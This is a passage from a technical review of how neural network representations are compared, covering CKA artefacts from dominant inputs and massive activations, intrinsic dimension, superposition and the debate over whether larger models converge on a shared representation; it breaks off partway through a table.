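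A few inputs can have this effect. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images have nearly identical activations that are 30 times as large as those for the other images, which point in many different directions. The ten images account for about 90% of the layer's variation. If a second layer also has very large activations for those ten, CKA between the layers is above 0.99, even if they arrange the other 990 images in unrelated ways. Debiased CKA is also close to 1, because the ten images are similar to each other, not only to themselves. Neighbour overlap with ten neighbours is only about 0.02, because every image counts equally.

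Nguyen and colleagues tested this explanation by leaving out the images with the largest values along the first component. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block in all three runs they examined of the 164-layer network, and in one run removing 1% was enough. Other kernels gave weaker blocks than the linear one, but removing the dominant images eliminated those blocks too.

They also made solid-colour images by filling a whole picture with the colour of a real image's top-left pixel. These produced even larger activations than the dominant images they came from. One network's dominant images had blue backgrounds and the other's had white. Each network responded strongly to a solid image of its own background colour, and less strongly to the other network's colour.

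The dominant images can change during training even when the heatmap looks stable. In a 110-layer network trained for 300 epochs, the heatmap hardly changed after epoch 20, but the network's representations were still very different from the final ones at that point, and its dominant images kept changing until much later.

### Training networks without blocks

Since the dominant images often shared a background colour, Nguyen and colleagues randomly altered the colours of the training images, which weakened the blocks. They also added a penalty to the training objective whenever the first component of a layer accounted for more than 20% of the variation. The penalty eliminated the blocks without reducing accuracy.

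| Training data | Network | Standard training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 164 layers, standard width | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38 layers, 10 times as wide | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 38 layers, 10 times as wide | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 224 layers, standard width | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 layers, 10 times as wide | 80.5% | 81.1% |

Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly mixes the outputs of parallel branches, also eliminated the blocks. Starting from a pretrained network weakened them, as did training on batches of 16 images instead of 128. The penalty, Shake-Shake and pretraining also made separate training runs more similar, so some of the disagreement between large networks probably comes from their dominant images. Nguyen and colleagues caution that these methods change training in other ways, so the gains in accuracy may not come from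 removing the blocks.

### Redundancy or a sensitive measure?

The layers in a block may be redundant, or CKA may be responding to a handful of inputs, and the experiments support both explanations. Linear probes and layer deletion, which don't rely on CKA, show that many of the layers inside a block contribute little to accuracy. But the near-identical CKA scores come from the dominant images. Without those images, the same layers no longer look nearly identical, although their usefulness hasn't changed.

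A block is therefore a reason to test whether layers are redundant, but does not prove that they are. It would help to repeat the deletion test on networks trained with the penalty. If these networks lost just as little accuracy, large networks would have redundant layers with or without blocks, and the dominant images would be a separate effect of spare capacity.

These experiments used large networks and relatively small image collections. Nguyen and colleagues left open whether the explanation extends to language models, which train on far larger and more varied data.

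### Blocks in vision transformers

Vision transformers also have blocks, and Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested whether the layers within them are interchangeable in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*. They compared each token's activations across layers by cosine similarity and divided the network into blocks of similar layers. They then trained a substitute network that replaced each block with a single shared layer applied repeatedly. With two shared layers, the substitute recovered 96% of the linear-probe accuracy of DINOv2, a widely used vision model, and with three it recovered 98%. In the original model, replacing a layer with another from the same block preserved accuracy, but using one from a different block made the model collapse.

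However, similar layers don't have to repeat the same computation. Tomar, Aasan and colleagues argue in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (2026) that small updates are enough to produce blocks in a network with skip connections. For example, if a layer adds an update one-fifth as long as its input and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between input and output is 0.98. After five such updates, all at right angles to one another, the similarity to the original input is still 0.91. Tomar and colleagues trained a single new layer to replace each group of similar layers, and the resulting networks were half as deep but remained competitive on natural images.

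Both studies support the idea that the layers are redundant, since far fewer distinct layers can do nearly the same job. But the substitutes needed training, so their success doesn't show that the original layers could simply be removed.

### Very large activations in language models

Researchers who compress language models often treat blocks as a sign of redundancy. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) used CKA to find blocks in the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) reports them in thirteen models with up to 14 billion parameters. Language models also have extreme activations, which can distort similarity scores in much the same way that the dominant images do.

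The usual source is the first token of a text, often a marker that is the same for every text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, show why one such token can dominate a layer. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and let α be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. The total along that direction is M + αR. The layer's largest direction must have at least this much, so its share of the whole is at least

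(M + αR)/(M + R).

If the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 99 others, the largest component accounts for at least 99.99% of the total squared length. Centring barely changes this, because subtracting the average of the 100 tokens leaves 99% of the first token's very large activation. In every layer with such an activation, the largest component then mainly separates the first token from the rest. If the inputs being compared are single tokens, any two of these layers will have a CKA close to 1, even if they come from different models.

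This can affect many layers in a row. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early layers create the extreme activations, which persist because each later layer only adds to what it receives. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the affected tokens in a given model point in very similar directions at every layer. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues blocked the step that creates the extreme activation in LLaMA3-8B, the middle layers no longer collapsed towards a single direction. They didn't measure CKA, but such a collapse would push it towards 1.

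Averaging over the tokens in a text doesn't remove the problem. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that such averages had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, including random pairs, until the researchers left out the first token. CKA would subtract this shared part if all the texts were equally long. When lengths differ, the first token makes up a larger share of the average in shorter texts, so the dominant component may mostly reflect text length.

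A single coordinate can also be extreme across many tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five coordinates dominated cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, removing one of the 768 coordinates left similarities that explained only 3% of the variation in the original ones. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet.

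*HAWK* (2026) found the same problem when using CKA to choose layers from SmolVLM-256M, a small model for images and text. From layer 11 onward, one coordinate carried most of the variation, and CKA between neighbouring layers was 1.000 through layer 28. The researchers had to remove the 32 coordinates with the most variation to get scores that differed between these layers.

The distortion depends on the model and on which tokens the researcher includes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variation in the affected layers. In Llama-3-8B, it found no activations above about 40, and it took hundreds of components to account for the same share of variation. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found extreme activations in almost every layer of Llama-3-8B when they looked at the first token.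 The choice of tokens may explain the difference. In three Gemma models, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found extreme activations only when the text began with the usual start marker.

Leaving out the first token is the simplest correction, but it doesn't deal with dominant coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In their tests, this brought the models' similarities between words closer to human judgements in almost all layers. But CKA is no longer invariant to rotation after standardising, and coordinates that are mostly noise get as much weight as any other. Neighbour overlap is a good check when only a few inputs are extreme, but a dominant coordinate that varies across all the inputs can also determine their nearest neighbours.

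Some blocks remain after correction. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *HAWK* reports a CKA of only 0.10 between layers 2 and 3, but at least 0.95 between each pair of neighbouring layers from 3 to 26. These scores don't show which layers can be removed without much loss of performance. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that the similarity between a layer's input and output was often only weakly or moderately correlated with the performance lost when that layer was removed.

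## How many dimensions of a wide layer are in use?

A layer's width only sets an upper limit on how many dimensions it uses, so researchers have to measure that number separately. A layer inside a block can have thousands of neurons while nearly all of its variation lies along one direction. Layers elsewhere in a network use more directions, but usually far fewer than their width.

### What width rules out

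A linear readout computes a weighted sum of a layer's neurons. With d neurons, at most d such sums can vary independently, so the activation matrix has rank at most d. *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Canatar and Pehlevan, 2022) points out that the Gram matrix also has rank at most d, and that a linear readout can't learn any part of a task that lies outside the directions the Gram matrix spans.

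However, a good representation need not use every available direction. Canatar and Pehlevan trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and examined the last two hidden layers (512 and 256 neurons). The Gram matrices of both layers became low-rank during training in the most accurate network (94.7% on new images) but kept their high rank throughout in the least accurate one (58.2%).

A narrow layer also limits the wider layers after it. If 10 neurons feed a layer of 1,000, the 1,000 weighted sums have a rank of at most 10. The activation function can then raise the rank. For example, a single neuron with activation t can feed 1,000 neurons that each compute max(0, t − b) with a different threshold b. As t changes, their activations trace a curve that can span up to 1,000 dimensions, even though t alone determines all of them.

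Language models have a bottleneck at the output, where a layer of a few thousand neurons produces scores for tens of thousands of tokens. The true log-probabilities form a table with one row per context and one column per token. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that if the rank of this table is greater than d + 1, where d is the width of the layer, the model gets the distribution wrong for at least one context.

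Getting the most likely token right is much easier, and two dimensions are enough for any vocabulary. If the tokens' output vectors are spread around a circle, a hidden vector that points at one of them has a larger dot product with it than with any other, and lengthening the hidden vector pushes that token's probability towards 1. A similar distinction applies to search engines that represent documents as vectors. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) notes that reproducing a table of relevance scores exactly takes as many dimensions as the table's rank. But according to *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026), separating any k relevant documents from all the others takes only 2k + 1 dimensions, however many documents there are, if the gap between their scores can be arbitrarily small.

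In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) argue that the output bottleneck does most of its harm during training. The error signal has one number for every token in the vocabulary, but only the part that lies in d directions reaches the earlier layers. In five families of language models, the norm of the lost part was 95% to 99% of the norm of the whole signal.

To isolate this effect, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same 4,096-wide transformer, varying only the rank of the output layer. The model with rank 4,096 needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with rank 32 reached after 11 billion. Even raising the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 improved the average benchmark score by 0.55 points. In an earlier experiment, *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) attached new output layers to finished models and trained only the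 new layers. Performance dropped noticeably only when the rank of these layers was below about 1,000. The difference between the two results fits the idea that a low-rank output layer matters most while the rest of the network is still learning.

### Intrinsic dimension across layers

The curve traced by the 1,000 threshold neurons has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one coordinate is enough to locate any point on it. Its effective dimension, measured by the participation ratio, can be higher because the curve bends.

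TwoNN, a common way to estimate intrinsic dimension, uses the distances from each input to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. In q dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power q, so the probability that r₂ is more than x times r₁ is x^(−q). On a line, r₂ is more than twice r₁ for half of the inputs, but in ten dimensions this is true for only about one input in 1,000. One version of the method estimates q by dividing the number of inputs by the sum of ln(r₂/r₁) over all inputs.

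Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to 14 image-recognition networks. The estimates typically rose in the early layers and then fell towards the output, a profile the researchers called a hunchback. In the VGG and ResNet families, the estimates peaked between 100 and 120. In the last hidden layer, they ranged from about 12 to 25, although these layers had 512 to 4,096 neurons. Networks with lower estimates in that layer made fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.94 between estimate and error. In VGG-16, about 200 principal components covered 90% of the variance, but TwoNN gave only about 18 dimensions, which suggests that the activations lie on a strongly curved surface.

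Language models have similar profiles. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers of many open-weight models. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found the same peak in models whose widths all exceeded 3,500, and its estimates of intrinsic dimension were orders of magnitude lower than the width. Some of these models had a second peak near the output.

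However, the rise in the early layers can't be a rise in the true intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove this in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, using the fact that almost all network layers are Lipschitz, meaning that they never stretch the distance between two inputs by more than some fixed factor. Such a layer can't spread a curve out into a surface, so the true dimension can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer. Yet the estimates rose in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and in an image network even within single classes of image.

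Schulte and Rügamer also show that these estimators greatly underestimate the true dimension when it is high. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) uses their work to explain that a rising estimate can reflect changes in the ratios between distances as a representation expands. The hunchback is a real pattern in how networks space neighbouring inputs, but it doesn't measure how many coordinates a layer uses.

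### Does widening a layer add dimensions?

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) examined six language models with widths from 768 to 2,048 and found that each model's highest TwoNN estimate was between about 19 and 22, or 1% to 3% of its width. By this estimate, the wider models used no more dimensions than the narrower ones, but an estimator that doesn't track the true dimension from layer to layer may also miss a difference between models.

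Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, used measures based on principal components instead. They trained small LLaMA-style models and varied the width of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, from one to eight times the embedding size. Besides the participation ratio, they computed an entropy-based measure, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the variance along component i. The table gives the values for the median layer at the smallest and largest widths.

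| Model size | Feed-forward width | Participation ratio | Entropy-based dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 512 → 4,096 | 11 → 46 | 112 → 975 |
| 130 million | 768 → 6,144 | 14 → 53 | 135 → 1,257 |
| 250 million | 768 → 6,144 | 20 → 80 | 221 → 1,777 |

Making the layers eight times as wide multiplied the entropy-based dimension by eight or nine, but the participation ratio only by about four. The participation ratio was erratic at the widths in between. In the largest model, for example, it was 65 when the layer was twice as wide as the embedding and 23 when it was six times as wide. For two of the three models, the confidence interval for the participation ratio's rate of growth with width includes zero.

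The two measures differ because the participation ratio squares each component's share of the variance, so small components barely affect it. Suppose ten components each explain 5% of the variance and 1,000 others share the remaining half equally. The participation ratio is about 40 and the entropy-based dimension is 200. If 2,000 components share that half instead, the participation ratio stays at about 40 but the entropy-based dimension rises to 283. Jha and Reagen conclude that widening mostly adds directions with little variance.

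Such directions have little effect on CKA or its chance baseline. With 1,000 inputs, the baseline would be about 0.05 for two layers like the 6,144-neuron ones in the middle row of the table, compared with 0.86 for white layers of the same width.

Widening can reduce the number of dimensions in use. One version of the 250-million-parameter model normalised activations after each block instead of before it. Widening its feed-forward layers from 1 to 2.67 times the embedding size made almost all the variance collapse onto one or two directions and raised perplexity from 27 to 1,428. Normalising the weights prevented the collapse and brought perplexity down to 25.

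### More features than neurons

A layer can have more features than directions with large variance. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that a network can store more features than it has neurons if few of them are active at once. Its toy network is trained to compress a list of features into a smaller number of neurons and then reconstruct the list. Each feature has its own direction in activation space. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the activations with that direction, adds a bias, and sets negative results to zero.

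With five features and two neurons, the best solution depends on how often the features are active. If they are often active together, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If they are rarely active, it keeps all five and arranges their directions as a pentagon. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures this packing by dividing the number of neurons by the sum of the squared weights. For a pentagon of unit vectors, the result is 0.4 dimensions per feature.

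Sharing directions causes interference. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while directions two steps apart have a dot product of −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the five readings before the bias are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The network sets the negative readings to zero and can cancel the 0.31 readings with a negative bias, using slightly longer vectors to offset the bias's effect on the active feature. But if the first and third features are both active, each has a reading of 0.19 instead of 1.

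This arrangement therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each of five features is independently active for 10% of inputs, two or more are active together for 8% of inputs. This rises to 81% if each feature is active for 50% of inputs.

### How much must the directions overlap?

Suppose a layer stores m features along unit directions in d dimensions, where m is greater than d. Let G be the m by m table of dot products between the directions.

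1. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself, so the diagonal entries of G add up to m, and so do its eigenvalues.
2. The directions lie in d dimensions, so at most d eigenvalues are nonzero. Their squares add up to at least m²/d, which is the total when all d are equal.
3. The squared entries of G have the same total as the squared eigenvalues. The diagonal contributes m, so the other m(m − 1) entries contribute at least m²/d − m.

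Dividing by the number of off-diagonal entries and taking the square root gives

root-mean-square overlap ≥ √[(m − d)/(d(m − 1))].

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the overlap is at least 0.030. Random directions have a root-mean-square overlap of 1/√d, or 0.032, so the best arrangement is only slightly better than a random one. Doubling the width to 2,000 lowers the minimum to 0.020.

An overlap of 0.03 causes little interference by itself, but interference from many active features adds up. If 100 other features are active with a value of 1, the typical error in a reading is about 0.3 when their overlaps have random signs, and 3 when all the signs are the same.

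Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how wide a layer must be for linear readouts to recover every feature accurately, if at most k of the m features are active at once. Keeping each overlap between feature directions below ε/k keeps the total error below ε, even in the worst case. Overlaps between random directions shrink as 1/√d, where d is the layer's width, so d has to grow as k². A width proportional to k² log m is enough, and Garg and colleagues prove that nearly as much is necessary. With nonlinear decoding, a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough.

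The number of features a layer can store thus grows exponentially with its width. But a layer must be about four times as wide for linear readouts to read twice as many simultaneously active features. Adding a bias and an activation function to each readout, as in the neurons of the next layer, doesn't help much.

### Interference and the fall of loss with width

Interference may help explain why wider language models predict text better. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks in which some features were more common than others. When a network dropped the rare features, its loss depended on how common those features were. When it kept nearly all features in superposition, its loss fell roughly as 1/d, as the squared overlaps did, for a wide range of feature frequencies.

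They then examined the output layers of four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and treated each token as a feature. The average squared overlap between the tokens' vectors again fell roughly as 1/d. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/d^(0.91 ± 0.04). They inferred a similar exponent, 0.88 ± 0.06, from published results for the Chinchilla language models. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width reduces this part of the loss by 47%.

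The striking agreement doesn't establish that overlap causes the loss. Random vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so the output layer could show this pattern without efficient packing. The larger models were also deeper, and Liu, Liu and Gore accept that depth should affect loss too. Widening only some layers, as Jha and Reagen did, would separate the effects of width and depth more cleanly.

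### The same features in different directions

Superposition makes single neurons harder to interpret, especially in narrow layers. If 64 features share 32 neurons, each neuron has to help store at least two features on average. With 8 neurons, that average rises to at least eight, unless the network drops some features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate that a neuron that mixes three features equally has a correlation of only 0.58 with a neuron that carries one of them.

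Two networks may also combine the same features differently. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks on 64 features, each active 10% of the time, starting the two networks in each pair from different random weights. They then compared how neurons combined the features that both networks had stored. For almost every neuron, the best match in the other network scored below 0.5.

Scores that ignore rotation don't solve this problem, because two ways of packing the same features are usually not rotations of each other. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, work out the effect on CKA. Suppose two layers of d neurons store the same m features, which are uncorrelated and equally variable, and each neuron is an independent random mixture of all of them. The two layers are then random samples from one population of possible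 neurons, so the earlier formula for layers with too few neurons, 1/(1 + c/d), applies. The population has m equally strong directions, which makes c about m and gives

CKA ≈ d/(d + m).

Two layers that store the same 10,000 features score only 0.09 if each has 1,000 neurons, and 0.50 if each has 10,000. RSA based on dot products approaches the same values. Simulations with 1,000 features closely matched the predictions.

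When neurons are random mixtures of features, sampling too few neurons has the same effect on CKA as packing too many features into them. Liu, Issa and colleagues suggest that weaker compression could explain why larger models have higher similarity scores. The low scores of narrow layers are misleading only when they are used to measure shared features.

Compression can even reverse a ranking of layers by similarity. Suppose layer A has 600 neurons and stores 1,000 features. Layer B also has 600 neurons and stores 1,000 features, but shares only 80% of them with A. Layer C has 200 neurons and stores exactly the same features as A. The earlier formula for partly similar layers gives a CKA of 0.30 between A and B, but 0.25 between A and C. Liu, Issa and colleagues found reversals of this kind in their simulations.

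The formula assumes that the two packings are unrelated. This is probably too pessimistic for networks trained on the same data, because they may give the most important features their own neurons or place features that often occur together in similar directions.

### Can sparse autoencoders recover the agreement?

If two layers hold the same features in different directions, extracting the features before comparing the layers should raise their measured similarity. Sparse autoencoders, described earlier, are one way to do this. In simulations with 1,024 features, Liu, Issa and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations alone. Comparing the extracted features restored most of the lost similarity, measured by linear regression, as long as the layers were wide enough for the features to be recoverable, which takes roughly 110 neurons when 32 features are active at once.

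Longon and colleagues compared their toy networks using soft matching, which pairs individual neurons or features. Replacing neurons with autoencoder features sharply raised the similarity score for networks of 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for networks of 8, possibly because the two smallest networks had stored different features. They then compared image networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. In a vision transformer, the same replacement raised the score in both layers they tested, and more in the deeper one. In ResNet50, it raised the score in a deep layer but lowered it in an intermediate one.

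In linear regression, one network's autoencoder features generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But predicting features from features usually scored lower than predicting neurons from neurons, perhaps because the errors of the two autoencoders added up. Features also predicted human brain responses to images better than neurons did, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer in one representative person. Longon and colleagues caution that the autoencoders may have built new features instead of recovering ones that the networks use.

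A larger test by Liu, Issa and colleagues compared 630 pairs of layers from two kinds of pretrained vision model, DINO and CLIP. In most cases, one model's autoencoder features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers trained the two autoencoders jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other model's features. Features trained this way might predict the other model better even if neither model used superposition.

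*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) measured similarity by neighbour overlap, whose chance baseline doesn't rise with the number of features. With ten neighbours and samples of 1,000 inputs, the overlap was typically higher for autoencoder features than for the original activations. It increased most between models that process different kinds of data, such as images and text. For some pairs of image models, the overlap fell.

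## Do larger models converge on the same representation?

The wide networks compared earlier learned the same task from similar data. Huh and colleagues claim much more broadly that networks are converging on one representation, even when they are trained on different data, for different purposes and on different kinds of input. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the shared representation is a statistical model of the world that produced both.

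Larger models are usually wider, so all the problems that width causes for measuring similarity also affect the claim that larger models converge on the same representation. Four later papers tested this claim on many of the same models and reached conflicting conclusions.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and data. They grouped the models by how well they did on a standard set of vision tasks and measured neighbour overlap within each group. Overlap was highest among the most capable models.

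"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models viewing 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with language models reading the matching captions. For every pair of models, it measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared, and kept the highest score over all pairs of layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Overlap was highest for CLIP models, which learn from pictures and captions together, and it fell when CLIP models were fine-tuned to classify images.

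The scores reached only about 0.16, so fewer than two of an input's ten neighbours were the same in both models. That is still far above the chance level of 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence. A model that has to do more tasks has fewer representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and deep networks favour simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow.

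They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. At its best, the dot product of its activations for observations a and b is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. For example, if cats and dogs each appear in 10% of scenes and both appear in 4%, the natural logarithm is ln(0.04/0.01), or 1.39. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions. A vision network and a language network then learn the same Gram matrix up to a constant. Centring removes the constant, so CKA between them would be 1.

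Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture conveys a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", a counterexample that Huh and colleagues discuss themselves. In their tests, more detailed captions raised the overlap. But Shi and colleagues point out that the theory predicts that models agree on all distances between inputs, while the evidence concerns only which inputs are neighbours.

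### The Aristotelian alternative

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of models, matching each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision transformers, on the same 1,024 pictures and captions. The ratio of width to number of inputs, d/n, ranged from 0.19 to 8, so chance agreement could have raised CKA much more for the widest models than for the narrowest.

Calibrating the highest score over all pairs of layers, by re-pairing pictures and captions, lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. It stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap and near 0.87 for the local version of CKA.

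Both models placed the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends mainly on the distances between close inputs, showed no similarity after calibration. Similarly, in comparisons between video and language models, neighbour overlap rose with the language model's ability when the video model was large enough, but calibrated CKA showed no trend.

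Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but not the other way round.

This doesn't undermine the original evidence, because Huh and colleagues relied on neighbour overlap, but it weakens the case for the stronger claim about distances. Even for distances, a correlation of 0.45 is above zero. Models could also be similar without a trend, since calibrated CKA could be well above chance for every pair without rising as the models improve.

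### When calibration removes a trend

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself can make the trend in CKA disappear. They compared four families of language models with the same 17 vision models. For each family, they computed the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest score over all pairs of layers, then averaged the correlation over the vision models. A value of 1 means larger language models always score higher. The table shows these averages before and after calibration.

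| Language models (parameters) | CKA | Debiased CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 5 models (0.56 to 7.1 billion) | 0.89 → −0.02 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| LLaMA-1, 3 models (7 to 30 billion) | 0.68 → −0.85 | −0.38 → −0.38 | 0.41 → 0.38 |
| OpenLLaMA, 3 models (3 to 13 billion) | 0.88 → 0.18 | 0.38 → 0.44 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Pythia, 7 models (0.07 to 6.9 billion) | 0.93 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

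Calibration subtracts a threshold, which Shi and colleagues found closely follows the highest chance baseline of any pair of layers. That baseline grows with effective dimension for CKA, but not for neighbour overlap or debiased CKA, whose trends changed by at most 0.06.

BLOOMZ shows how this can mislead. From the smallest model to the largest, the highest CKA score rose from 0.336 to 0.384 and the threshold rose from 0.135 to 0.184. Both rose by about 0.05, so the margin between them stayed at 0.20 and the trend disappeared. However, the highest scores mostly came from the last layers of the language models, while the highest baseline usually came from the first two layers. When the researchers instead subtracted the threshold for the layers with the highest score, the trend was 0.76.

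The same explanation doesn't work for LLaMA-1, where the highest scores and the highest baselines both occur in late layers. The threshold rose by 0.033 from the smallest model to the largest, but the score rose by only 0.014. Debiased CKA, which needs no threshold, already had a negative trend before calibration. In this family, the rise in plain CKA was probably chance agreement, which calibration should remove.

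The result depends on the choice of layers as well as the correction. When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers or only last layers, calibrated CKA rose with size in all four families, with trends between 0.50 and 1.00. Larger LLaMA-1 models were more similar to vision models at those depths, even though their best-matching layers were not. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

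The evidence from LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA is weak, because three models would show a perfect trend by chance one time in six. Their larger models are also deeper and wider, and the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 was trained on more text. The Pythia models are a better test because they were all trained on the same text in the same order. Calibrated CKA rose with size in this family, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibration would lower the trend by at least 0.10.

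They also question why the highest score is inflated. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, the highest score rose with the number of layers, but the simulated layers were unrelated to each other. In the real models, searching all the layers raised the average chance score by less than 0.0001 above that of the single pair with the highest baseline, so the inflation depended on how high that baseline was.

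### Width, effective dimension and preprocessing

To find out whether width itself produces a trend in CKA, Shi and colleagues reduced every model to its 128 largest principal components, so all layers had the same number of coordinates. They then compared BLOOMZ models with vision models at fixed depths, after subtracting the average chance score.

When the researchers normalised each input's activations to length 1, the reduction did not change the trends at the middle or last layer. When they also truncated extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had done, the trend stayed the same at the middle layer and fell slightly at the last layer, from 0.92 to 0.85.

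The number of coordinates therefore doesn't explain the trend, which is consistent with the formula for the chance baseline. In BLOOMZ, the effective dimension of the first layers rises from 134 in the smallest model to more than 240 in models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. The test doesn't rule out an effect of width on learning, because the reduction keeps anything a wider model learns differently in its 128 largest components.

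Preprocessing had a much larger effect. With truncation, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without it, the same models and inputs gave trends of −1.00 and −0.92, meaning that larger models were less similar.

A likely reason is that language models have extreme coordinates, which can distort neighbour overlap as well as CKA. Without truncation, CKA averaged at most 0.014 above chance, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 with truncation, so the reversed trend in CKA is based on scores close to zero.

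### Larger test sets

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs are about the nearest 1%. With so few pictures, an input's nearest neighbours may have little in common with it, and two models can agree on them because the set contains no closer matches. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by searching for neighbours among many more pictures and captions.

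Neighbour overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, measured with ten neighbours, fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions to 0.008 among 15 million. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in a language model might be a caption that names the same model of car. Both are good matches, but they don't count as overlap because they belong to different pictures.

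Although the overlap falls from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million, it rises relative to chance, from about 14 times the chance level to about 12,000 times. Koepke and colleagues reply that this rise is irrelevant, because two identical representations would agree on neighbours however many inputs are compared. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets.

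The overlap between vision and language models was stable as the test set grew when the researchers always counted 1% of the inputs as neighbours. Among a million pairs, better language models no longer had a higher overlap with DINOv2 when the researchers counted ten neighbours, but they did when the count was 10,000, or 1%.

Koepke and colleagues also extended the original comparison to 55 language models. When ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models didn't follow the trend line fitted to the older ones, and their overlap with DINOv2 levelled off. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by text prediction or HellaSwag scores. All these comparisons used DINOv2 models, so the overlap might level off at a higher value with a newer vision model.

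Shi and colleagues reply that a larger test set with a fixed number of neighbours tests a finer scale, since an input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it when the set has more inputs. They measured overlap on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. The table uses the median rates of decline they report to show how making the set ten times as large affects overlap.

| Pairs of models | Overlap with ten neighbours after a tenfold increase in inputs |
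|---|---|
| Language models that differ only in random seed | 98% of its previous value |
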